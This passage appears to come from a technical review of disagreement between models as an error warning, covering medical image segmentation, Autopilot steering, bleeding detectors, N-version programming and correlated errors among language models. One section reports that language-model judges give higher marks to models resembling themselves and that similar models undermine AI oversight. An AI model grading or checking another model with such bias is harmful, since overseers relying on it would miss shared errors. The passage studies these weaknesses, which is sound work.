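The benchmark by Zenk and colleagues is better evidence for disagreement as a warning. They compared ways of detecting bad outlines on six sets of scans, including scans of brain tumors, hearts and prostates. The average Dice score between five networks was the best method overall, and it beat the average pixel-by-pixel entropy of the same ensemble. A likely reason is that pixels along an object's edge are almost always uncertain, so a large object gets a low average confidence even if its outline is good. Comparing whole outlines mostly avoids this problem, but it can still miss errors that the networks share. On one scan from the kidney set, the networks agreed on a wrongly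 outlined region, so their agreement score was high despite the failure.

### Disagreement over longer predictions

Disagreement can also lose its value as a warning when models predict many steps ahead. Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied this in *Nothing to Disagree About* using a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after each action so that a robot can plan before it moves. In their simulation, a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a surface. They trained three predictors with different random initializations and training samples, then compared the predictors' disagreement with the error in the block's predicted position.

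The rank correlation between disagreement and error fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by step 15. A value of 1 means that disagreement ranks the predictions perfectly by their error, and 0 means no relation. A robot that plans 15 steps ahead would therefore get little help from disagreement in deciding how much of its plan to trust.

The warning also failed when the physics changed. After the researchers made the floor slippery, the position error rose to 2.8 times its normal level, but disagreement fell by 23%. An alarm threshold that flagged 5% of normal runs flagged only 2% of the runs on the slippery floor. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13%.

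Khan and Šiljak traced this to how the predictors used their input. Each received three video frames but made almost no use of how the block had moved between them, so it could not detect that the floor had changed. Khan and Šiljak expect that more varied starting points would not help, because every predictor would still make little use of the same evidence. The study covers one simulated task and three lightly trained predictors, so other world models may do better.

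Khan and Šiljak also compared each one-step prediction with the next real frame, and the difference did roughly double on the slippery floor. This simpler check needs no second model, but it comes one step too late to prevent the first mistake.

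## Warnings on single cases in driving and medical imaging

The recall of a disagreement warning depends on how often the models make the same errors, which researchers can measure only on cases with known answers. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019), an early MIT study of such warnings, tested them on photographs and on Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot.

### Two image classifiers

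The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard test in which a model assigns each of 50,000 images to one of 1,000 categories. The primary model, ResNet-50, misclassified 25.2% of the images, and the checking model, VGG-16, misclassified 29.0%. Their answers differed on 11,645 images, or 23.3%.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% |
| Both networks combined, no human review | 24.4% |
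| Human review of 23.3% of images, chosen at random | 19.3% |
| Human review of the images on which the networks disagreed | 10.7% |

Fridman and colleagues assumed a reviewer who is always right, rather than having anyone review the images. A reviewer who mislabeled one disputed image in ten would leave an error rate of 13.0%, which is still a large improvement.

The warnings caught 57.6% of ResNet-50's errors, and 62.4% of the warnings pointed to a real error. This precision is high partly because ResNet-50, the primary model, was wrong on a quarter of all images. Few hospitals would use a model with that error rate, and a more accurate model would make fewer errors for the warnings to catch.

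The researchers concluded that the two networks "do not fail the same way", but their figures suggest a large overlap in errors. Both networks were wrong on about 10,100 images, compared with about 3,700 expected by chance, which is an error correlation of about 0.66. Disagreement still caught many of these joint errors because, with 1,000 categories, the networks often chose different wrong answers. VGG-16 was right on only about 2,500 of the 12,600 images that ResNet-50 got wrong. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers always match, so the same overlap would have given a recall of about 20%. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence of how well disagreement would work on tasks such as detecting a bleed.

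### Autopilot and a second steering network

In the driving test, the primary model was the first generation of Autopilot, and the checking model was a network that estimated the steering angle from a forward-facing camera. The data came from 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 Teslas. For each second of video, the software added up the differences between the two steering angles over 30 frames and issued a warning if the total passed a threshold. The best threshold corresponded to an average difference of about 3.3°.

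The team had no record of when Autopilot steered wrongly, so it instead used 6,500 disengagements, moments when the driver took over or Autopilot handed back control. It treated the five seconds before each disengagement and the second after it as risky, and everything else as ordinary. In a test on equal numbers of risky and ordinary moments, the warning classified 90.4% correctly.

The paper's abstract describes this result as predicting 90.4% of disengagements, but the figure is the accuracy over risky and ordinary moments together. Accuracy on a test split evenly between the two is a poor guide to precision on the road, where risky moments are rare. The paper gives only the average of the two error rates, so the table uses an assumed rate of 9.6% for both.

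| Share of moments that are risky | Warnings per 100,000 moments | Correct warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 50,000 | 45,200 | 90% |
| 2.6%, as in the 420 hours of driving | 11,700 | 2,350 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 9,680 | 90 | 0.9% |

The middle row counts every disengagement as risky, but drivers also take over for harmless reasons, such as leaving the freeway. If one moment in 1,000 is truly risky, fewer than 1% of warnings are correct. The warning would be on for almost six minutes of every hour, although less than four seconds of that hour would be risky. For half the warnings to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.6% to about 0.09%.

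Two features of the design probably inflate the result or limit its use. A sixth of each risky period comes after the disengagement, when the driver may already be steering, so the software may be comparing the network's steering with the driver's instead of Autopilot's. The checking network also learned to steer from recordings of Autopilot. If Autopilot regularly makes the same mistake in some kind of scene, the network will tend to learn it too and raise no warning.

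Fridman and colleagues also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, where it compared the two steering angles and updated a screen within 200 milliseconds. They report that it seemed to warn the driver of difficult situations several times during an evening rush hour. The demonstration shows that a car can run the comparison fast enough, but they don't give the number of warnings or false alarms.

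### Five networks checking a bleeding detector

The Stanford monitor for bleeding detectors, which Fang and colleagues call the Ensembled Monitoring Model, is a more realistic test because the primary model it checks is a commercial product. They released the study as a preprint in May 2025, and *npj Digital Medicine* published it that October. The five checking networks have different designs and were trained on 18,370 public scans. In the preprint, they sort the 2,919 test scans into four groups.

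| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the detector | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If a single dissenting network is enough to trigger a warning, the warnings catch 454 of the detector's 592 errors, a recall of 77%. But this rule produces 1,302 warnings in total, a precision of 35%, and would send 45% of all scans for a closer look.

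The detector did unusually badly on these scans, missing 532 of 1,315 bleeds (a sensitivity of about 60%). *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pools 51 studies and finds an average sensitivity of 94.5%. With a better detector, precision would probably be lower.

The models were also sometimes unanimously wrong. All six classified 964 scans as having no bleed, but 117 of those scans (12%) had one. This rate is high largely because 45% of the scans in the test set showed bleeding. If only 5% of scans had a bleed and the models' error rates stayed the same, just under 1% of the unanimous "no bleed" results would be wrong. Fang and colleagues warn that a wrong but unanimous result could give doctors false confidence.

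They therefore use three levels of confidence instead of a simple warning. If all five networks agree with the detector, the radiologist can trust its output more than usual. If at least three networks disagree with a "bleed" output, or all five disagree with a "no bleed" output, the radiologist should set the output aside and read the scan as usual. In every other case, confidence stays the same. The team chose these thresholds with radiologists after seeing how accurate the detector was at each level of agreement. They probably used the test scans for this, which would make the results somewhat too favorable.

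### How prevalence decides whether warnings pay

Fang and colleagues resampled their scans to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a bleed, and assumed that the radiologist always gives the right answer after a warning. The table shows roughly what their figures imply for "no bleed" outputs in 10,000 scans. It compares their strict rule, which gives a warning only if all five networks disagree, with the loose rule, which needs only one to disagree.

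| Scans with a bleed | Bleeds the detector misses | Strict rule: misses found / false warnings | Loose rule: misses found / false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,210 | 230 / 110 | 950 / 3,040 |
| 15% | 610 | 115 / 130 | 470 / 3,690 |
| 5% | 200 | 40 / 140 | 160 / 4,130 |

As bleeds become rarer, the warnings catch fewer of them, while the number of false warnings rises slightly. Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings about "no bleed" outputs are worthwhile only at 30%. They base this on a comparison of the percentage gain in accuracy with the percentage of unnecessary reviews. This gives a missed bleed about the same weight as an unnecessary review, which seems wrong for an emergency department.

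Reading times allow a better comparison. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites averages of about 8.5 minutes for a normal head scan and 13 to 14 minutes for one with a bleed. If every warning leads to one extra reading, the strict rule at 5% takes about 45 minutes of a radiologist's time for each missed bleed it finds. Many hospitals would surely accept that. The loose rule takes almost four hours per missed bleed at 5%, but about 40 minutes at 30%.

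A hospital could therefore use a loose rule for inpatients, who had the highest rate of bleeds at Stanford, and a strict one in the emergency department, where the rate was lowest. The strict rule's main weakness is that it finds only about one in five of the missed bleeds.

Warnings about "bleed" outputs follow the opposite pattern. At 30% prevalence, requiring at least three networks to disagree produces about 175 warnings per 10,000 scans, and about half are right. At 5%, it produces about 130, and nearly nine in ten are right. When bleeds are rare, most of the detector's "bleed" outputs are false alarms, so a warning about one of them is usually right.

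The monitor generally improved as the team added networks, though some measures improved little after the fourth. In their later policy brief, Fang and colleagues report that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, so a hospital should check the warnings separately for each group of patients.

### How different the checking model needs to be

A hospital adding a checking model has to choose between training a second copy of its existing model and using a different design. Gupta and Singla (2026) compared these options on colonoscopy images in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*. The primary model outlines polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. An outline counted as a failure if its Dice overlap with the expert's outline was below 0.5, and the primary model failed on 236 of the 1,223 test images.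 The warning score was the Dice overlap between the primary model's outline and the checking model's.

| Checking model | How it differs from the primary model | AUC, all images | AUC without blank outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | Different design, trained separately | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| UNet++ | Different design, trained separately | 0.938 | Not reported |
| Twin | Same design, trained separately from a different random start | 0.923 | 0.783 |
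| MedSAM | Different design, but guided by the primary model's output | 0.863 | Not reported |

MedSAM came last, although its design differs most from the primary model's. It needs a box marking where to look, and the researchers drew this box around the primary model's outline. If the primary model outlined the wrong spot, MedSAM examined the wrong spot too.

The AUCs calculated over all images are misleadingly high. In 177 of the 236 failures, the primary model outlined nothing, although every test image contained a polyp. Software can detect a blank output without a second model. At its best threshold, MedSAM flagged exactly those 177 images, so it added nothing to that check. Its AUC on the remaining images works out to about 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

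The twin's score counts 130 shared errors as successful warnings. On these images, both the twin and the primary model outlined nothing, so they agreed that there was no polyp, but the scoring rule treats any blank outline as complete disagreement. The rule works on this test only because every image has a polyp. During a real colonoscopy, it would keep raising warnings on healthy bowel when both models correctly outlined nothing.

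The blank outputs do show why a different design helps. The primary model wrongly left 202 images blank. SegFormer-B0 also left 25 of them blank, while the twin left at least 130 of them blank. Gupta and Singla dropped the 25 images from the test because both the primary model and SegFormer-B0 had left them blank.

SegFormer-B0 was also useful when the primary model did draw an outline, but much less so than the main results suggest. At the best threshold, its overall recall was 89% and its precision 76%. Excluding images where the primary model's output was blank, it caught 34 of 59 failures with about 100 warnings, a recall of 58% and a precision of 34%. On the same images, it did far better than two checks that need no second model. Its AUC was 0.876, compared with 0.621 for running the primary model again on altered copies of the image and 0.709 for judging an outline by how round it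 is.

### Outlines from five versions of one model

Developers who use fivefold cross-validation already have several models that can check one another, because the method trains five models, each leaving out a different fifth of the training data. In *AI in the Loop*, Gottlich, Korfiatis and colleagues (2023) used such models at the Mayo Clinic to flag doubtful outlines of kidney tumors. They calculated the Dice overlap for all ten pairs of models and flagged a scan if the median fell below the typical overlap between two human experts (0.90 for CT and 0.825 for MRI).

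| Scans | Flagged | Average Dice, all scans | Average Dice, flagged | Average Dice, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, own collection | 8 of 50 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| MRI, own collection | 8 of 50 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| CT, outside collection | 122 of 300 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

The outside scans are the most interesting because they involve a distribution shift, with the typical tumor only about a third as large as in the training data. The robot predictors that Khan and Šiljak tested disagreed less when the floor became slippery, but the kidney models disagreed more on the outside scans. The outlines that passed the check were about as good as on familiar scans.

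But the system flagged 41% of the outside scans, and the average improves only because it leaves out the flagged outlines, which somebody still has to fix. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, give an idea of the time involved from another of the Mayo Clinic's programs, which outlines arteries in the head and neck. The median time to finish a case was 19 minutes when staff started from the program's outline and 44 minutes when they started from nothing. A false warning that makes staff discard a usable outline could lose that saving.

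The thresholds also need care, because the one for MRI came from a study of 17 patients with Wilms tumor, a childhood kidney cancer, while the Mayo patients were adults. Gottlich and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure how much their own experts differ, and call for a study that tests the warnings in real time.

Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT-Seg*, tested the same idea on many more body parts, with networks that outline 126 structures. They counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.7. On CT and MRI scans from outside collections, disagreement among five fold models detected failures with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.60 to 0.83 for a single network's own entropy. Reviewing the 20% of structures with the most uncertain outlines would catch 75% of failures for one of their two network designs and 81% for the other.

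These results exclude structures that the network missed completely, since there was no outline to compare. This has little effect on the overall figures, unlike in the polyp study, because there were only 75 such cases for one design and 88 for the other, among thousands of failures. It matters more to a doctor who relies on the software to notice that an organ is there. The reference outlines are also imperfect. Hémon and colleagues suspect that some came from another program with little correction, so a few "failures" may be correct outlines that differ from that program's.

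Their results complicate the conclusion from the polyp study. Comparing two models of different designs gave an AUC of 0.84 to 0.92, no better than comparing five models of one design. More models can make up for less variety, possibly because five models give ten pairs to compare and two give only one.

But any two of the five fold models share three-quarters of their training data, so an error in that data can affect all five. *In search of truth* (2025) compared six anatomy models without reference outlines and found errors in the ribs and vertebrae of four of them. Those four were trained on the same data, so comparing only them might have missed the errors.

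### When the reviewer makes mistakes

These experiments measured errors in labels, steering and outlines, but none followed patients or drivers to see whether warnings prevented harm. The ImageNet and Stanford results also depend on the assumption that the reviewer never makes a mistake. That assumption matters most when real errors are rare, because the reviewer then spends most of the time on outputs that were already correct.

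At 5% prevalence, the loose rule for the bleeding detector finds about 160 missed bleeds in 10,000 scans but also sends about 4,130 correct "no bleed" outputs for review. If the reviewer wrongly changes one in 26 of these to "bleed", the reviews create as many errors as they remove. The first-year resident at Esbjerg wrongly flagged 9.2% of bleed-free scans, which would mean about 380 new false alarms here. The overall error rate would rise, though the reviews might still help patients because a false alarm does less harm than a missed bleed. Under the strict rule, the same resident would create about 13 false alarms and find more than 35 missed bleeds.

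The evidence from live use concerns a related kind of disagreement, between a program and a human reader. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports on LungIMPACT, a randomized trial in which the program and the reader disagreed about at least one finding on roughly 30% of the X-rays. Expert radiologists reviewed 26,505 (94%) of these X-rays. Readers said they could dismiss most of the program's false findings quickly, so extra work need not rise in proportion to the number of disagreements.

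However, doctors later diagnosed cancer in some patients whose reader had dismissed a finding by the program. The researchers know of only a few cases in which the reader definitely made an error, and they want to examine the rest in detail. A trial of warnings triggered by disagreement between two models would need the same kind of follow-up, because a dismissed warning that seems false at first may turn out to be right.

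## Why different models make the same mistakes

A disagreement warning misses any error that both models make, so its value depends on the models making errors on different cases. Software engineers made a similar assumption about N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program: they expected the versions to fail on different cases. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption on a large scale in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

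### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students could consult textbooks but not each other, and every program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

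The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed. The published test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 joint failures, a tenth as many.

Some pairs of programs had failures that overlapped almost completely. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those cases, although less than one shared failure would be expected by chance. Checking the Virginia program against the Irvine one could have revealed those failures only if their wrong outputs differed.

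The programmers often made the same mistake in reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. But programs that share a mistake don't always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Each of their programs failed at least 71 times for this reason, but two or more of them failed together only eight times.

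The experiment covered a single problem, the longest program had about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. More experience may not have helped much, though, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

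### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the heart of their idea as the recognition that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

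P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is above zero and joint failures are more common than they would be if the programs failed independently. In both rows of the table, each program fails on 1% of inputs overall. Recall is the share of one program's failures that a second program would reveal, assuming two failing programs give the same output.

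| How hard the inputs are | Both programs fail | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every input has a 1% chance of failure | 0.01% | 99% |
| A tenth of inputs have a 10% chance, the rest have none | 0.1% | 90% |

If all the failures came from 1% of inputs on which every program fails, recall would be zero.

This model assumes that all the teams work the same way, so they all find the same inputs hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends it to teams that use different methods and shows that this reduces the chance of joint failure. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. The covariance can be negative, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. In the second row of the table, if a different tenth of the inputs were hard for the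 other method, the two programs would never fail together. Two models therefore need different weaknesses, which separate development alone doesn't guarantee.

Combining programs can reduce failures even when the programs share some of them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated how often majority votes among three programs would have failed in the Knight and Leveson data. An average program failed on about 698 of a million cases, while an average vote would have failed on 37, or 19 times fewer. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one. However, six of the 27 programs never failed, so voting would have been unnecessary for anyone who could have identified one of them.

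The size of the gain is also hard to predict. In a second experiment with 20 programs, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on the test conditions. The gain tended to be smaller when the programs were more reliable, but the Knight and Leveson data mostly showed the opposite. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict which pattern will hold.

Cost used to be another obstacle, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people have started experimenting with them again. A second language model is also cheap to run as a checking model, so it matters how similar language models' errors are.

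### Accurate models resemble each other more

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. A disagreement warning would miss these errors, because only differing answers trigger it. Across 71 models in Stanford's Helm collection of test results, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Across 349 models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

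On Helm, models' accuracy was a better predictor of matching wrong answers than whether they came from the same company. Two models' wrong answers matched about 2 percentage points more often if they shared a company, and about 13 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added only about 5 points, slightly less than sharing a company (7 points) or a basic design (8 points).

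*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would give the same answer if they were independent. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 81% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 0.3%, so expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, they exceed expected agreement by 6.7 percentage points out of a possible 18.7, which gives a similarity of about 0.36. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

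Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, accurate models are all marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such questions make up a larger share of a model's errors when it makes few real ones. But the trend is still a reason not to assume that better models will be better at checking each other.

When one model judges another's answers directly, it also tends to favor models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues asked a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family to mark free-text answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). The pattern also held beyond model families, with all nine judging models giving higher marks to models that resembled them, even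 after a correction for accuracy.

Models from different companies can also be very similar. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A hospital that buys models from two companies should therefore compare their errors before treating them as independent checks.

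### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel of similar models adds. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the most common choice among 100 people. The average error correlation between two judges was 0.391. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *r*,

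effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. On the other 22 items that all nine got wrong, they split between the two wrong answers, so comparing their answers would at least have raised a warning.

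The sample was chosen to include many items on which people disagree, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on clearer tasks. But human disagreement explains little of the overlap. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. The models therefore seem to share other weaknesses. One was a tendency to report contradictions where people found none, which accounted for about half of the wrong answers on the 51 items that every judge got wrong.

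The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On two other sets of sentences, the best judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving the more accurate judges more weight barely helped, because no weighting can add information that the votes don't contain.

### Why pairwise figures miss joint failures

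Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Chen's prediction of this rate from the error correlations between pairs of models was 2.1%, or about seven problems. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high, with an uncertainty range of 1.7 to 3.4.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more models fail together. The table shows two possible sets of results for three models on 100 yes/no questions.

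| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Questions each pair gets wrong together | 2 | 2 |
| Questions all three get wrong | 2 | 0 |

In set A, all three models get the same two questions wrong. In set B, each pair of models shares errors on a different two questions, which the third model answers correctly. The error correlation is 0.11 for every pair in both sets. But when one model is the primary and the other two check it, the warnings catch eight of its ten errors in set A and all ten in set B.

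To predict the joint rate, an analyst has to assume how the pairwise overlaps fit together, and standard assumptions leave out questions that defeat everyone. Suppose every model fails on a share *h* of questions and otherwise fails independently at rate *a*. Then *m* models all fail at the rate

P(all fail) = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a*ᵐ

If *h* is 5% and *a* is 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of questions, three on 5.8%, and five on 5.03%. Adding models brings the rate closer to 5% but never below it. This is an extreme version of Eckhardt and Lee's varying difficulty. It also fits Chen's finding that the prediction was exact for two models and got steadily worse as the group grew.

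The 5.2% may be too high. Chen's best single model solved only 83.6% of the problems in the test, MATH-500, although leading models had already solved well over 90% of them by 2025. The automatic grader may have rejected correct answers because of how the models wrote them, which could make every model appear to fail the same problem. Chen found a similar pattern in programming, where 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 hard problems, but five is a small number.

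Question format also affects how often all the models fail together. For each of 79 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on ten of the questions. A weak model sometimes guesses correctly when there are only a few options, so multiple-choice tests can hide how much the models' gaps in knowledge overlap. But free answers also leave more room for different mistakes. Chen counted whether all the models were wrong, not whether they gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers might still have raised a warning on some of the ten questions.

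### When a vote fails but a warning could work

A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so weaker models could outvote better ones.

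At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A voting system can't use this because it can't identify which model is right, but a reviewer might be able to. Suppose Gemini is the primary model and a warning is issued whenever any of the other 14 disagrees. Gemini was wrong on 29 questions, and all 15 models were wrong on only five, so the warnings would have caught at least 24 of its errors, a recall of 83% or more. But there would have been at least 205 warnings, and only about 12% of them would have flagged a Gemini error. A hospital or law firm would need a higher threshold for warnings or fewer, better checking models.

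Many of the hardest questions had faults that no choice of models could fix. Some referred to a document that the models hadn't received, one depended on a court ruling issued after their training, and another had a typo in an answer option. Models that receive the same incomplete input can all fail for the same reason, whoever made them.

Manrique and colleagues also found that the models grouped by ability rather than by company. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more with Gemini than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model. But this comparison includes correct answers, which accurate models share anyway, so it's weaker evidence about shared errors than the figures from Kim and colleagues.

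### Clinical models that fail together

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They formed four ensembles of three models and counted how often all three chose the same wrong answer, an error that checking for disagreement would miss. This happened on an average of 5.9% of questions when the models answered without reference text, and 6.5% when they were given text from a radiology reference site. The figures in the last row are calculated from these averages.

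| Ensemble | Same wrong answer, own knowledge | Same wrong answer, with reference text |
|---|---|---|
| Three sizes of Qwen | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, medium size | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, mostly very large | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama, Qwen and Mistral, mixed sizes | 4.5% | 6.0% |

Mixing model families didn't consistently reduce shared errors. The all-Qwen ensemble had the most shared errors without reference text but tied for the fewest with it. The differences are small: 7.5% is 15 questions and 4.5% is nine. The ensembles also differed in accuracy as well as in family.

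The ensemble of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek is the most worrying. With retrieved reference text, its majority vote was wrong on 26 questions. All three models chose the same wrong answer on 18 of them, so disagreement would have flagged fewer than a third of the errors. Without the text, the vote was wrong on 29 questions, and all three models chose the same wrong answer on 14. Every model received the same text, which may have led them to the same mistakes.

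The most dangerous errors clustered on a few questions. A radiologist had marked wrong answers as high-risk if they could plausibly cause meaningful harm or delay. Across all 34 models in the study, about 12% of answers were high-risk, and 15 of the 200 questions accounted for nearly half of these. On one question, all 34 models were wrong, and 33 chose a high-risk answer.

Better information reduced shared errors far more than mixing model families did. When the models received a clinician's explanation of the case with one distracting sentence added, the models in each of the first three ensembles in the table gave the same wrong answer on 2% of questions or fewer. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so no hospital could expect an improvement this large. But the result suggests that providing a missing laboratory result or an earlier scan may reduce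 shared errors more than adding another model.

### What makes models differ

Models can differ in their random starting point, design, training data, or developer. The table compares the measured effects of some of these differences in language models. The studies used different tests and measures, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Comparison | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model, or six different models of similar accuracy | Chen | Error correlation 0.80, or 0.42 |
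| Same or different basic design | Kim and colleagues | Wrong answers match 8 points less often if different |
| Same or different company | Kim and colleagues | Wrong answers match 2 to 7 points less often if different |
| Same or different model family, 15 leading and cheaper models | Chen | Error correlation 0.53 or 0.46 on one test, 0.40 or 0.38 on another |
| Same or different model family, 15 open models | Gorbett and colleagues | Error correlation 0.36, or 0.26 |

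Asking one model the same question several times helps least, because the model repeats most of its mistakes. Using different models helps modestly more. In Chen's comparison, a group of three different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than three answers from the best single model.

Retraining the same design from a new random start produces a different model, but often one too similar to the original to catch its mistakes. In the polyp study, a model retrained this way repeated far more of the primary model's blank outputs than a model with a different design did. A different design helps only if the checking model processes the whole input independently.

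Training data is probably an important source of shared errors, but its effect is hard to study because companies seldom disclose the data they use. The four anatomy models with errors in the ribs and vertebrae were all trained on the same data. If the people who labeled that data made a systematic mistake, changing a model's design or random starting values would not remove it. A checking model trained on scans from another hospital, with labels from other radiologists, would have a better chance of catching it.

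The last row of the table comes from the most careful test of mixing model families. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models drawn from 15 open models in five families. For this part of the study, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell whether a claim was true from each model's internal activity rather than its written answers. They then counted how often two models' probes both accepted a false claim.

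Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With a second type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues found that, in the three families with more than one model, correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors and chance overlap for the rest.

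| First type of probe | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected by chance | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Shared errors | 9.8% | 8.9% |

The chance overlap depends on how accurate the two models are, and changing the family does little to change it. A less accurate checking model from another family could even increase shared errors. Individual pairs varied far more than these averages, from 0.5% to 29%. An operator should therefore measure shared errors for the actual pair, on cases with known answers, instead of choosing a checking model by its maker.

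### Finding shared errors without known answers

Gorbett and colleagues propose a contradiction check that doesn't need cases with known answers, which are often scarce. It uses pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. When two models each accept both claims in a pair, they are both wrong about the false one, so the fraction of such pairs is a guaranteed minimum for their shared-error rate.

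The maximum is much less informative. Suppose two models judge 1,000 pairs. On 30 of them, both models accept both claims. On another 800, there is exactly one claim that both accept, which could be true or false. The rate at which both models accept the false claim is therefore at least 3%, but it could in principle be as high as 83%.

A positive minimum proves that the models share errors, but they may also share errors when the minimum is zero. On three of the test sets, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes too often. In the shared errors it missed, at least one model had consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. A model trained to avoid contradicting itself would make almost all its errors this way, so the check would work worst on such models.

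The check also requires pairs of claims that can't both be true. If both are true, two models that accept both claims are right, and the guarantee fails. Medical claims can easily have this problem. For example, "the patient has a bleed" and "the patient has a tumor" can both be true. The check also doesn't suit a bleeding detector that gives one yes or no per scan, because it can't be asked the opposite question.

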